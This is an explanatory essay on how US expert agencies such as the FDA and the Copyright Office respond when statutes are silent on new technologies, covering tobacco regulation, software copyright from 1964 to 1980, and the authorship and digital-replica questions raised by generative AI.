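# How US expert agencies handle new technology when the law is silent

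## What statutory silence means and what an agency can do about it

A US expert agency is a body that Congress creates by statute to administer a particular field of law, with a staff who know that field. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medicines and medical devices, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees aircraft and airspace, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) oversees telephone, radio and cable networks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive practices across most of the economy. The Copyright Office registers creative works and advises Congress. The Commerce Department runs export controls and, through one of its institutes, develops technical standards.

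These agencies may do only what a statute authorises, and a court can strike down anything else they do. Most of the statutes are old. Congress passed the FTC's founding act in 1914, the FCC's in 1934 and the FDA's main act in 1938. Although it has amended all three many times, officials still have to apply them to products that nobody in those Congresses had imagined. Lawyers use "statutory silence" to describe text that leaves open whether, or how, it applies to a new technology. An agency facing such silence cannot really abstain, because if the agency does nothing, the product goes on sale.

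### Three kinds of silence

The least troublesome silence is a gap in a statute that plainly applies. The dispute behind the U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) began with such a gap. Nobody doubted that the federal fisheries act covered herring boats, or that the government could put observers aboard to monitor the catch, but Congress had not settled who would pay the observers in that fishery. The National Marine Fisheries Service decided that the boat owners should. Some gaps are deliberate. Congress often tells an agency to do what is "appropriate" or "reasonable" so that the agency will supply the detail.

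A statutory term whose scope is unclear causes more trouble. The Clean Air Act puts special requirements on any new or modified "stationary source" of pollution. In the early 1980s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states treat a whole plant as one source, so a company could add a polluting boiler if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. Environmental groups thought each piece of equipment was a source. The Act applied to the plant either way, but the definition of "stationary source" determined whether a change such as the new boiler had to meet the special requirements.

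An agency is in the worst position when it is unclear whether it has any power over a product at all. In the 1970s the American Public Health Association petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission to regulate cigarettes that yielded more than 21 milligrams of tar. The Commission replied that its statute gave it no authority over cigarettes. A district judge disagreed, but before the Commission could act, Congress settled the question in 1976 by excluding tobacco from the statute. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted this episode in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000).

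In practice, an unclear word is hard to separate from a doubtful power, because a lawyer can nearly always restate a dispute about power as a dispute about a word. The FDA's later claim of authority over cigarettes formally depended on the definitions of "drug" and "device", but the case would decide whether the FDA could regulate an entire industry, and the justices treated it that way.

### What an agency can do

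The strongest tool is the legislative rule, a regulation that binds the public as a statute does. The agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the significant ones, and publishes a final text with its reasons. A year is quick for this process. Contested rules take several years, and lawsuits usually follow. The agency must go through the same procedure to repeal a rule, which makes it harder for later officials to undo. A court can also strike a rule down, and Congress can cancel it, which the Congressional Review Act of 1996 makes easier for recent rules.

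Guidance is a document in which an agency states how it reads the law or means to use its powers. An agency can issue it in weeks, without a comment period, because it does not itself bind the public. Companies often comply anyway, because it shows what the agency's inspectors and lawyers will look for. A new agency head can withdraw it quickly. If officials start to treat it as mandatory, a company can sue, arguing that the agency has made a rule without the required procedure.

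An inquiry is a formal request for information that an agency makes before deciding what to do. Some inquiries are public notices that anyone may answer, and others are compulsory orders to named companies. Neither kind changes what the law requires of a product. An inquiry takes months or years and produces a factual record that can support a later rule or lawsuit, though an agency can also use one to appear active.

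An agency can apply an existing statute to one company's conduct, in its own tribunal or in federal court, and put off deciding how the statute applies to the technology in general. Most firms settle by accepting a consent order, usually without admitting that they broke the law. The order binds only that firm, although its competitors will read it closely. A settlement can take a year or two, and a contested case far longer. Because a settlement leaves the agency's legal theory untested, a later defendant may challenge the theory in court and win.

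Enforcement discretion is an agency's announced choice not to enforce a requirement that it says it could enforce. It takes almost no resources, and since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) courts have mostly declined to review decisions not to enforce. The requirement stays in force, however, and a firm that has built a business relying on non-enforcement has little protection if new leadership starts enforcing the requirement.

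Where no general rule fits, an agency can also grant case-by-case approval, which permits one product or operator by exemption, waiver or special condition. The applicant gets a firm legal answer, and the agency gains operating experience before it writes a general rule. But staff must review every application, so a procedure that works for ten applicants a year will not work for ten thousand.

Finally, an agency can leave the question to Congress, often with a report or a recommendation. Deferring this way has no legal force and may lead to nothing. If the agency tells Congress that it lacks a power, a court may also hold it to that statement decades later.

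### The limits that courts set

Agencies have wide freedom to choose among these tools. The leading case is *SEC v. Chenery* (1947). Managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was reviewing plans to reorganise the company. No rule forbade the purchases, but the SEC refused to let the managers profit from them on the same terms as other shareholders, a standard it first announced in their case. The Supreme Court upheld the order. It reasoned that an agency cannot foresee every problem and may need experience before it can write a general rule, so it must be free to choose between rules and individual orders. Justice Robert Jackson objected that the managers had broken no law in force when they bought the shares, and critics of enforcement-first strategies have made the same objection ever since. The Court recently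 limited such strategies in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), which held that defendants are entitled to a jury trial in federal court when the SEC seeks civil fines for fraud.

An agency's freedom not to act also has limits. In 1999 a group of organisations petitioned the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The EPA refused in 2003, arguing that it had no power to do so and that regulating would be unwise even if it did, given the scientific uncertainty and the President's other climate policies. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Court held by five votes to four that greenhouse gases fell within the Clean Air Act's broad definition of "air pollutant". It also held that the EPA could still decline to regulate them, but only for reasons connected to the statute, such as a judgment that the gases did not endanger health or welfare. The duty to give such reasons begins with a petition,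 and an agency that is slow to reply can still put them off for years.

For forty years, *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) governed who decided what an unclear statute meant. A judge first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, the judge followed Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even one the judge would not have chosen. The agency could also change its reading later and receive the same deference.

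On June 28, 2024, *Loper Bright* ended *Chevron* deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which directs the reviewing court to decide "all relevant questions of law". He wrote that an ambiguity is not a delegation of power to the agency, since Congress may have failed to consider the question or agree on an answer. He also wrote that every statute has one best reading, which judges must find. The government had argued that agencies know their subjects better, that deference keeps federal law uniform, and that filling gaps involves policy. Roberts answered that judges can consider an agency's expertise without being bound by it, and that deference is least appropriate when the ambiguity concerns the agency's own power.

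Under the new approach, an agency keeps its discretion where the best reading of a statute is that Congress granted it, either expressly or through a word like "reasonable". The judge then only identifies the boundaries and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. Elsewhere, an agency's interpretation has only its power to persuade, and the Court singled out interpretations that date from around the time of enactment and have stayed the same since. An agency facing a new technology can seldom offer an interpretation that old, since the technology usually arrived decades after the statute. It can offer a consistent one only if its leaders don't change its position. Murdick and Daniels (2024), in *The death of the Chevron doctrine complicates U.S. policymakers' efforts*, urged agencies to govern AI through their existing powers rather than new regulations, but conceded that the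 ruling would raise questions about what those powers are. Their advice makes sense for gaps in statutes that plainly apply, but it helps much less where it is unclear whether the agency has the power to act at all.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims authority of vast economic and political significance, especially authority it has never used before, needs "clear congressional authorization." A plausible reading of a vague phrase is not enough. The Supreme Court named the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which concerned a shift away from coal power. It used similar reasoning to block a vaccine mandate covering 84 million workers and the cancellation of $430 billion in student loans.

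The most recent test was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026. Six justices held that a 1977 emergency statute, which lets the President "regulate" importation, does not authorise tariffs. Only Chief Justice Roberts and two others relied on the major questions doctrine. Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result with ordinary tools of interpretation. Ronald Levin, a scholar of administrative law, concluded in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) that the doctrine may now matter less, partly because Justice Amy Coney Barrett described her version of it as just ordinary interpretation. That conclusion may be premature. The principal dissent, which three justices supported, argued for a foreign affairs exception to the doctrine, which suggests that they accept it in other cases.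 An agency that claims a large new domestic power should probably still expect a majority to require clear statutory language.

### Presidential control after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Under *Loper Bright*, agencies benefit from interpreting a statute consistently, and a ruling two years later made consistency harder for some of them. The FTC has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and Congress had allowed the President to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying only that their service did not fit the administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, six justices sided with the President and overruled *Humphrey's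 Executor*. The FTC makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies under some 80 statutes. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that all of this is executive power and that those who wield it must answer to the President.

The Court formally decided only the FTC's case, and on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors. But the Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), judged that the President can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will. Little changes for the FDA, FAA and Commerce Department, which already answered to Cabinet secretaries whom the President could dismiss. The Copyright Office, which is part of the Library of Congress, doesn't fit this pattern. A day after *Slaughter*, the justices let the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter,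 stay in her post while she contests her dismissal, without ruling on the merits, as Roll Call reported in *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job*.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution also values continuity and stability in government. But she also pointed out that the FTC's priorities had shifted under Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden even while its commissioners were protected from removal, which makes the loss of stability look smaller. Roberts thought independence had merely moved influence from the President to Congress. The ruling mainly changes how quickly a new President can take control. A new President could always name the FTC's chair at once, but had to wait for vacancies to gain a majority. In early 2025, the commission was evenly divided until the dismissals. Now a President can replace the whole leadership in the first week.

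This gives an agency dealing with statutory silence more reason to issue legislative rules. New commissioners can drop guidance, enforcement priorities and enforcement discretion immediately, but to repeal a legislative rule they must go through notice and comment again. Under *FCC v. Fox* (2009), they must also acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. Congress could restore some obstacles to policy change in other ways. The Congressional Research Service mentions quorum requirements and supermajority votes, though these can make commissions act slowly or not at all.

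### Tobacco, 1914 to 2009

The FDA's history with tobacco illustrates most of these points. In 1914 the Bureau of Chemistry, the FDA's predecessor, announced that it had no power over tobacco unless the seller made medical claims for it. The FDA kept that view for eight decades. In 1977 the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health petitioned for regulation, and the agency refused. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 1980, saying that any expansion of the statute was "the job of Congress".

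Congress can override an agency that acts first, as it did with the FTC's rule on cigarette warnings. In January 1964, a week after the Surgeon General's report on smoking, the FTC proposed requiring every cigarette pack and advertisement to warn that cigarettes may cause death from cancer. It finalized the rule by June. Congress asked for a delay, and in 1965 it replaced the rule with a milder warning on packs only and barred requirements for any other health statement on packs or in advertising.

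In August 1995 the FDA reversed its position and argued that cigarettes were devices for delivering a drug. Its governing act defines a drug to include articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". The agency said that nicotine has such an effect and that manufacturers intend it, because it is foreseeable, smokers want it, and the companies had designed cigarettes to deliver it. The FDA received more than 700,000 comments, a record for the agency. Its final rule of August 1996 banned sales to anyone under 18, required photo identification from buyers under 27 and restricted advertising aimed at the young. The FDA had found that 82% of adult smokers had their first cigarette before they turned 18.

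The industry sued, and in March 2000 it won in *Brown & Williamson* by five votes to four. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for the majority that the act requires any device on the market to be reasonably safe for its intended use. The FDA had documented at length that cigarettes are not, so if they were devices the agency would have to ban them. But Congress had passed six tobacco statutes since 1965, all assuming that cigarettes would stay on sale. The FDA argued that a ban would be dangerous because addicts would suffer withdrawal and a black market would grow. O'Connor answered that this compared the dangers of two policies, while the act requires a judgment about the safety of the product.

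The majority also relied on history. Congress had legislated while the FDA repeatedly told it that the agency had no authority, and the majority reasoned that Congress had thereby ratified that position. In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer argued that the FDA's earlier statements were conditional, because they rested on the difficulty of proving what manufacturers intended. He also called it perverse to read the act as forcing the FDA to choose between a total ban and nothing. This is the stronger criticism, because the outcome left a more dangerous product less regulated than safer ones. The major questions doctrine grew from O'Connor's closing argument that Congress could not have meant to delegate a decision of such economic and political significance "in so cryptic a fashion". The end of *Chevron* deference would not have changed the result, because the majority applied *Chevron* and found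 that Congress had already answered the question.

Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 and directed it to reissue most of the 1996 rule. The agency did so in 2010.

### Four tests

Whether a strategy worked depends on what one asks of it, and four questions recur.

An agency's action counts as having survived in court if a judge reached the merits and upheld it. A consent order or guidance document that nobody challenged counts as untested, which is weaker. The 1996 rule did not survive in court.

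A policy is durable if it remains in force, in substance, under a new President or agency head who might have preferred something else. The FDA's refusal to regulate tobacco easily met this test, lasting 80 years, which shows that a durable policy need not be a good one.

An agency succeeds in Congress if lawmakers later write its approach into law or grant the power it lacked. It fails if Congress overrides it, as it did to the FTC in 1965. Congressional inaction is harder to classify because it leaves the agency's strategy in place but gives the agency no new authority.

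An agency's action is timely if it takes effect while it can still change how people make, sell or use the product. Tobacco is the worst case by this measure. The FDA did not have both the power to regulate tobacco and the rule it had wanted until 2010, 46 years after the Surgeon General's report and nearly 14 years after the agency first issued the rule. The FDA estimated in 1996 that tobacco-related illness was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year.

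## The Copyright Office and computer programs, 1964 to 1980

The Copyright Office has much less power than the FDA. It cannot ban a product or fine a company. Its examiners check claims to copyright and register them, and when an owner accuses somebody of copying, a court decides whether the copyright is valid. So when companies began sending it computer programs in the early 1960s, the Office only had to decide whether to register the claims, a narrower question than the FDA faced with cigarettes.

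### Why programs were a hard case

The statute in force was the Copyright Act of 1909, which covered "all the writings of an author" and did not mention computers. A programmer usually writes in source code, which other programmers can read. Another program then translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that control the machine. In the 1960s object code was stored on punched cards or magnetic tape. Few people doubted that copyright could cover source code, which looked like ordinary text. Whether it could cover object code was less clear, because programmers did not intend object code for human readers.

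The obvious precedent concerned player pianos, which sound notes when air passes through holes in a paper roll. Manufacturers cut at least a million rolls in the United States in 1902 and paid composers nothing. A music publisher sued over two songs and lost. In *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908), Justice William Day defined a copy of a musical composition as a written or printed record of it "in intelligible notation". Even the people who made the rolls could not read them as music, so he concluded that the rolls were parts of a machine and not copies. Day accepted that manufacturers might be profiting from music they had not paid for, but he thought that was a matter for Congress. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes concurred because of earlier decisions, but complained that the result gave copyright less scope than its purpose required. By Day's reasoning, a tape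 that holds a program is hard to distinguish from a piano roll.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Baker v. Selden* (1879) also caused difficulty. It held that the copyright in a book explaining a bookkeeping system did not stop other people from using the system. A program partly describes a procedure and partly carries it out, so a copyright in the program might give its owner control of the procedure, which is a matter for patent law.

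### The rule of doubt

According to Mostly IP History's *Fifty-Five Years of Software Copyright* (2019), the first known application to register a program, one on magnetic tape, came from North American Aviation in 1961. In February 1963 the Office registered a different program, a General Dynamics code for calculating how neutrons diffuse. The 1961 application was still pending, and the Office had still announced no policy, in April 1964, when John Banzhaf, a law student at Columbia, submitted two short programs, one on tape and one published in a student newspaper. The newspaper program was awkward for the Office, which would normally register an original contribution to a periodical.

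On May 19, 1964, the Copyright Office announced that it would register computer programs. The announcement described two kinds of program: a list of steps for a computer to carry out, and a body of reference data for it to consult. Preparing either kind usually involves choosing, arranging and editing material, as preparing a reference book does. The Office in effect compared a program to a how-to book or a volume of tables, and it put programs in Class A, the class for books.

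The Office then called two questions doubtful, whether a program is the "writing of an author" and whether a tape or a deck of cards is a "copy" that the Office can accept. It applied its rule of doubt, the standing policy of registering a claim wherever there was reasonable doubt. George Cary, the assistant register, explained that nobody could be sure whether the piano-roll and bookkeeping cases applied to punched cards and tape, so the Office gave applicants the benefit of the doubt. But it relied on *White-Smith* to refuse sound recordings for another eight years, probably because courts had already ruled on them.

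Registration required that the program contain enough original authorship, that the owner had published it with a copyright notice, and that the deposit include a version people could read. An owner who had published only a tape therefore had to send something more, such as a printout of the whole program. The Office then had a text much like the others it registered, which avoided the piano-roll problem at the filing stage. The problem would still arise if an owner sued a competitor for duplicating the tape.

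The Copyright Office said it would work out the details of registering programs from experience. In the year to June 1965 it registered 16 programs, 13 of them from printouts alone (Copyright Office, 1965). One applicant, who had deposited magnetic tape, warned that a full printout would stand about twelve feet high, and the examiners accepted the beginning, a portion from the middle and the end instead. In a much later notice, the Office asked all applicants for roughly the first 25 and last 25 pages of source code.

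A certificate issued under the rule of doubt settled very little, because a judge could still hold that programs were not writings or that object code was not a copy. Pamela Samuelson (2012) explained in *The Uneasy Case for Software Copyrights Revisited* that these certificates reflected the Office's doubts and went to owners who were prepared to argue in court that their programs qualified. But registration mattered because the 1909 Act required owners to register before suing for infringement. By registering programs, the Office allowed the question to reach a judge, whereas a refusal would have kept most owners out of court.

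### Few registrations

Software developers showed little interest in registering their programs, and registered only about 200 in the first five years. *Dissent of Commissioner Hersey*, part of a national commission's 1978 report, put the total by January 1, 1977 at 1,205. Two computer manufacturers, IBM and Burroughs, accounted for 971 of them. A trade newsletter estimated that programmers were then writing about a million programs a year.

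Companies had developed many of these programs for their own use or for a single customer and never published them, so the programs could not be registered under the 1909 Act. Developers also relied heavily on trade secrecy, and depositing a readable copy would have disclosed their secrets. Samuelson suspects that the doubt about validity stated on the certificate also deterred some developers. The registration figures somewhat understate interest in copyright, because a published program with a proper notice could have copyright without registration.

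In 1970 Stephen Breyer, then a Harvard law professor and later the author of the dissent in the tobacco case, doubted that the software industry needed copyright, because independent firms' sales of programs had grown from $12 million to $320 million in six years almost entirely without it. He also worried that strong protection would make programmers write code in odd ways just to avoid resembling somebody else's.

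### The freeze and the commission

Congress was meanwhile slowly rewriting the whole copyright statute, a project that the Copyright Office's *Annual Report of the Register of Copyrights* (1975) traces back to 1955. A bill reached Congress in July 1964, two months after the announcement on programs. It passed the House in 1967 and then stalled, largely over cable television. When the bill began to move again in 1974, Congress gave the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU) three years to study the problems of computers and photocopying.

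Congress passed the new Copyright Act in October 1976. Section 117 kept the law on using copyrighted works in computers as it stood on December 31, 1977, so that the Act would not change owners' rights over such uses before the commission reported. The Office could still register programs, and the House committee wrote that "literary works" included programs to the extent that they contained a programmer's original expression.

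The commissioners later disagreed about what Congress had meant. The majority concluded in CONTU's *Final Report* of July 1978 that Congress had clearly intended to protect programs, and noted that nobody had challenged the 1964 decision. They added that judges sometimes accept the Office's practice, as they had in denying copyright to typefaces. Hersey replied that the congressional committees had mentioned programs only in passing, and that the only authority for those remarks was a 1964 announcement full of doubt. Hersey's objection was reasonable, because the Office had registered programs when it was unsure of the law, and the majority was citing that practice 14 years later as evidence that the law was settled.

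The majority recommended that Congress state explicitly that copyright covers programs, to the extent that they embody an author's original creation. CONTU also asked Congress to repeal the freeze and to let anyone who rightfully possessed a copy of a program copy or adapt it for their own use. Users needed permission to copy because loading a program into a computer's memory makes a copy of it.

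These proposals relied on a distinction between the text of a program and the process it carries out. The majority compared a program to the written rules of a game, whose copyright owner can stop others from republishing the rules but not from playing the game. Likewise, a competitor could make a computer do the same job as long as it wrote its own code. If there were only one practical way to write the instructions, copying them would not infringe. The argument depended on programmers having a real choice of how to write a program, and a witness from the Association for Computing Machinery testified that there were hundreds of programs for translating the language FORTRAN into machine code. CONTU admitted that the line between text and process would become harder to draw, and left that decision to the federal courts.

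### Hersey's dissent

Hersey, the novelist who wrote *Hiroshima*, rejected the comparison with written instructions because printed instructions tell a person how to do something, while a program in its usable form does the work itself. He compared such a program to a cam, a shaped machine part that can make a drill advance, pause and retract. He argued that a cam also embodies a series of instructions, but nobody would call it a literary work. He urged Congress to exclude programs from copyright in any form capable of controlling a computer.

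Hersey also argued that software companies did not need copyright. The commission had not heard of a single misappropriation that other laws could not remedy. A study it funded, mainly of smaller software firms, had found copyright "of monumental insignificance to the industry". The pressure for copyright came from large manufacturers, and he suspected that they wanted to lock their software into their own hardware.

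Hersey's dissent had better evidence about the industry of 1978 than the majority did. Samuelson calls the majority's report "almost devoid" of empirical information about it. But Hersey's rule, which would have protected source code but not object code, would have worked badly a few years later, when companies were selling programs to the public on disks and chips. Customers rarely saw the source code, and anyone who wanted to steal a program copied the object code. Hersey was also unsure where protection should end, and offered Congress three possible cut-off points, one of which would have excluded even source code in a formal programming language.

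### The 1980 amendment and *Apple v. Franklin*

While Congress considered the proposals, a federal judge in Illinois reached a conclusion close to Hersey's in *Data Cash Systems v. JS&A Group* (1979), a case about a copied chip from a hand-held chess computer. The judge likened source code to an architect's plans and object code to the finished house, and ruled that copyright did not cover the object code. The appeals court affirmed in 1980 on other grounds.

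On December 12, 1980, Congress repealed the freeze and defined a computer program as a set of statements or instructions for use "directly or indirectly in a computer". It also allowed the owner of a copy to duplicate or adapt the program where necessary to run it, and to make backups. Congress adopted the commission's text almost word for word, but wrote "owner" where the commission had proposed "rightful possessors". That left customers who only license their software in a weaker position.

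The courts soon had to interpret the amendment when Apple sued Franklin Computer. To make its machine compatible with the popular Apple II, Franklin had copied 14 of Apple's operating system programs, which manage a computer's internal functions. Franklin admitted the copying but argued that copyright could not cover an operating system. In July 1982 a district judge refused to order Franklin to stop before trial, citing "some doubt" about whether copyright covered the programs. Three days later, in a dispute over a video game, the federal appeals court above that judge held that copyright protects object code.

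The same appeals court reversed the district judge in August 1983. Judge Dolores Sloviter wrote in *Apple Computer, Inc. v. Franklin Computer Corporation* (1983) that a computer can use only object code "directly", so the 1980 definition had to include it. She added that Congress did not distinguish operating systems from other programs. The piano-roll decision no longer mattered, because the 1976 Act protected works that people can perceive only with the help of a machine. Apple's claim was consistent with *Baker v. Selden* because it covered Apple's instructions, not the method behind them. If somebody could write a different program to do the same job, copyright protected Apple's version. Franklin argued that there were few ways to achieve full compatibility with software written for the Apple II, but Sloviter called compatibility a commercial objective irrelevant to the question. The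 Supreme Court dismissed a petition for review in 1984 without deciding the case, according to the Villanova Law Review's *Copyright—Copyright Act of 1976* (1984).

### How the 1964 decision fares on the four tests

Nobody challenged the decision in court, and the judges who later upheld software copyright relied on the new legislation, not on the Office's reading of the 1909 Act. *Data Cash* suggests that an earlier challenge might have succeeded, at least for object code.

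The policy lasted through several changes of leadership, though none of them tested it much. Cary, who had explained the 1964 decision, became Register in 1971. Barbara Ringer, who took over in November 1973, had been in charge of examining claims when the Office made that decision. David Ladd replaced her in 1980 (Copyright Office, *Report of the Register of Copyrights*, 1980), when Congress was about to settle the matter.

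Congress fully accepted the Office's position, confirming that copyright covers programs and building on the existing system. This took sixteen years but still came in time, because the mass market for software was only just beginning in 1980. The Office received about seven thousand programs in fiscal 1983 alone (Copyright Office 1983), compared with about two thousand registrations under the 1909 Act by CONTU's count.

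The Office had advantages that few agencies can expect. Little money depended on software copyright in 1964, and a registration cost competitors nothing until an owner sued, so nobody had much reason to fight the policy of registering programs. Congress or a court could also have reversed the policy easily while there were only a few hundred certificates. Reversing it later would have been harder because, as CONTU observed, no class of works in American history had ever lost copyright protection after gaining it.

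The commission had a defined subject and a deadline, and it produced text that Congress could enact. The freeze also let the 1976 Act pass without a fight over computers. Agreement was easier because the commission left the hardest problem, separating a program's text from its method, to the courts, which have struggled with it ever since.

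## The Copyright Office and generative AI, 2018 to 2026

In November 2018 Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He listed the author as the "Creativity Machine", an AI system he had built, and claimed the copyright for himself as the machine's owner. The Copyright Office had long accepted that programs could be copyrighted, but Thaler wanted it to recognize one as an author.

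His question seemed eccentric until 2022, when companies released generative AI systems, which produce pictures or text from a typed description called a prompt. Millions of people soon had images they had asked for but not drawn. The same systems could imitate a singer's voice, and their developers had built them by copying huge numbers of books, pictures and songs, usually without permission. The Office handled these problems separately. It decided the authorship question itself, because it considered the existing law clear enough. It asked Congress for a new statute on digital replicas, which are realistic imitations of a person's voice or appearance. It published a long analysis of the copying of works to train AI, but left the decision to the courts.

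### Whether a machine can be an author

The Office refused Thaler's application in 2019 and made the refusal final in February 2022. In 1964 it had registered computer programs despite its doubts, but it saw no doubt to resolve in Thaler's favour, because its examining manual had required a human author since 1973. A refusal also does less harm to an applicant than it did in the 1960s, because under the Copyright Act of 1976 a refused applicant can still sue an infringer and can ask a court to review the refusal.

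Thaler asked for review and lost twice. In March 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Shira Perlmutter had become Register of Copyrights, the head of the Office, in 2020. The 1976 Act does not define "author", so Judge Patricia Millett looked at how the rest of the statute uses the word. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, it can pass to a surviving spouse or children, and an owner must sign a document to transfer it. Millett reasoned that these provisions make sense only if the author is a person. Thaler pointed out that companies count as the authors of what their employees create. Millett answered that the Act says only that an employer is "considered" the author, which implies that somebody else made the work.

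Millett also noted that the Office already required a human author when Congress passed the 1976 Act. After *Loper Bright*, courts still give weight to an interpretation that old and consistent, although her reasoning depended mainly on the text. She did not decide how much a person must contribute. Thaler had told the Office that the machine made the picture on its own. In court he argued that he was the author because he had built and operated the machine, but the judges held that he had raised the point too late.

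On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Court, had recommended this, while groups on both sides of the debate had asked for a ruling (IPWatchdog, *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image*, 2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis noted that the Court can still take up the issue in a later case (*US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works*, 2026).

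India's copyright office also rejected the picture in August 2026, but only because Thaler had named a machine as its author. The office found the image original enough to qualify, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from August 2026* (2026). Indian law treats the person who causes a computer to generate a work as its author. Congress has never enacted such a rule, so in the United States a picture that a machine makes on its own has no copyright owner.

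### How much a person must contribute

Most people who use AI contribute something to the work themselves, as Kris Kashtanova did with the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*. The Office registered the book in September 2022, then learned from Kashtanova's social media posts that the AI image generator Midjourney had produced the pictures. In February 2023 it cancelled the certificate and issued a narrower one that covered the text and Kashtanova's selection and arrangement of the words and pictures, but not the pictures themselves. Kashtanova had written hundreds of prompts to get the images right, but the Office said that a Midjourney user, unlike a photographer, cannot predict what the tool will produce.

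On March 16, 2023, the Office turned this reasoning into guidance that took effect the same day, without a comment period. Applicants must disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial, leave it out of the claim, and describe what they did themselves. They must also correct earlier registrations that omitted this disclosure. The Office compared a prompt to a client's instructions to a commissioned artist, who is the author of the resulting picture.

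The Office then asked the public about the rule as part of a wider inquiry. About half of the more than 10,000 comments addressed copyrightability, according to Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability*. In its report, released on January 29, 2025, the Office kept the rule and did not ask Congress to act. Copyright can protect AI output "only where a human author has determined sufficient expressive elements", according to *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025).

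To illustrate the problem, the Office asked an AI system for a picture of a cat in spectacles and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The picture had all of these, but the system also supplied the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, clothes under the robe and an incongruous human hand. The Copyright Alliance, a lobbying group for copyright owners, describes the example in its *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*.

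Suppose an illustrator starts from this prompt. The prompt may be protected as writing if it is original enough, but the illustrator doesn't own the picture, because the system determined most of what a viewer sees. Running the prompt forty times and keeping the best result doesn't change this. The Office compared revising a prompt to rolling dice again, which gives the user more pictures to choose from but no more control over any of them. If the illustrator instead picks twelve of the pictures, puts them in order and writes a caption for each, copyright covers the captions and the arrangement. A rival could reuse any single picture but could not copy the book. If the illustrator also paints out the human hand and redraws the cat's face, the new face may be protected, while the newspaper and the fog behind it remain free for anyone to use. Small changes don't qualify for protection, and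 the Office had found one of Kashtanova's edits, to a character's mouth, too slight.

The Office's line between human and AI authorship is harder to defend in close cases. Jason Allen used at least 624 prompts to make a picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, and in September 2023 the Office refused to register it because he would not disclaim the part that Midjourney had made. Yet in January 2025 it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, whose maker had used AI to replace about 35 regions of an image one at a time. The Office treated the second image differently because its maker had decided where each element went. Critics reply that a street photographer also depends on accident and still owns the copyright. The Office conceded that its answer on prompts could change if the tools gave users more control.

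The authorship policy has done well on the four tests. An appeals court upheld its core in Thaler's case, which did not involve the rule on prompts. Allen's suit, filed in Colorado in 2024, did raise that rule. The policy has also outlasted a change of President. The Trump administration defended the refusal of Thaler's application while trying to dismiss the Register who had refused it. Congress has neither approved nor overridden the rule. The guidance appeared quickly, eight months after Midjourney opened to the public.

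### Voices and faces

Copyright protects a recording of a song but not the singer's voice. Some states let people sue over commercial use of their identity, but protection varies widely and some states offer very little. The Office could not fill this gap by interpretation because no federal text covered it. On July 31, 2024, it published the first part of its AI report, which recommended a federal law on digital replicas.

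The Office proposed that the law protect everybody, not only celebrities, and make it illegal to distribute a replica of someone's voice or likeness while knowing that it is a replica and that the person has not agreed to it. People could license their likeness but not sell it outright, since a young performer might otherwise sign away their voice for life. Online services would avoid liability if they removed replicas after a complaint, and courts would weigh each claim against freedom of speech. Some artists also wanted protection for their style, but the Office advised against it because copyright law deliberately leaves style free for others to use.

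A bipartisan group of senators introduced the NO FAKES Act on the same day, and new versions followed in both chambers in April 2025. The bill would give people a national right over replicas of their voice and likeness. Civil liberties groups objected that platforms would take down lawful parody rather than risk a lawsuit. Congress passed a narrower statute, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a request.

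A House subcommittee took up the broader subject again at a 2026 hearing. The Copyright Alliance welcomed this as a sign of progress in *Hearing Confirms Congress is Moving Ahead with Legislation to Protect Creators*. Kim's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from September 2026* (2026) described a burst of activity on copyright bills just before the midterm recess. But when members left to campaign, more than two years after the Office's recommendation, Congress had not enacted a general right against replicas.

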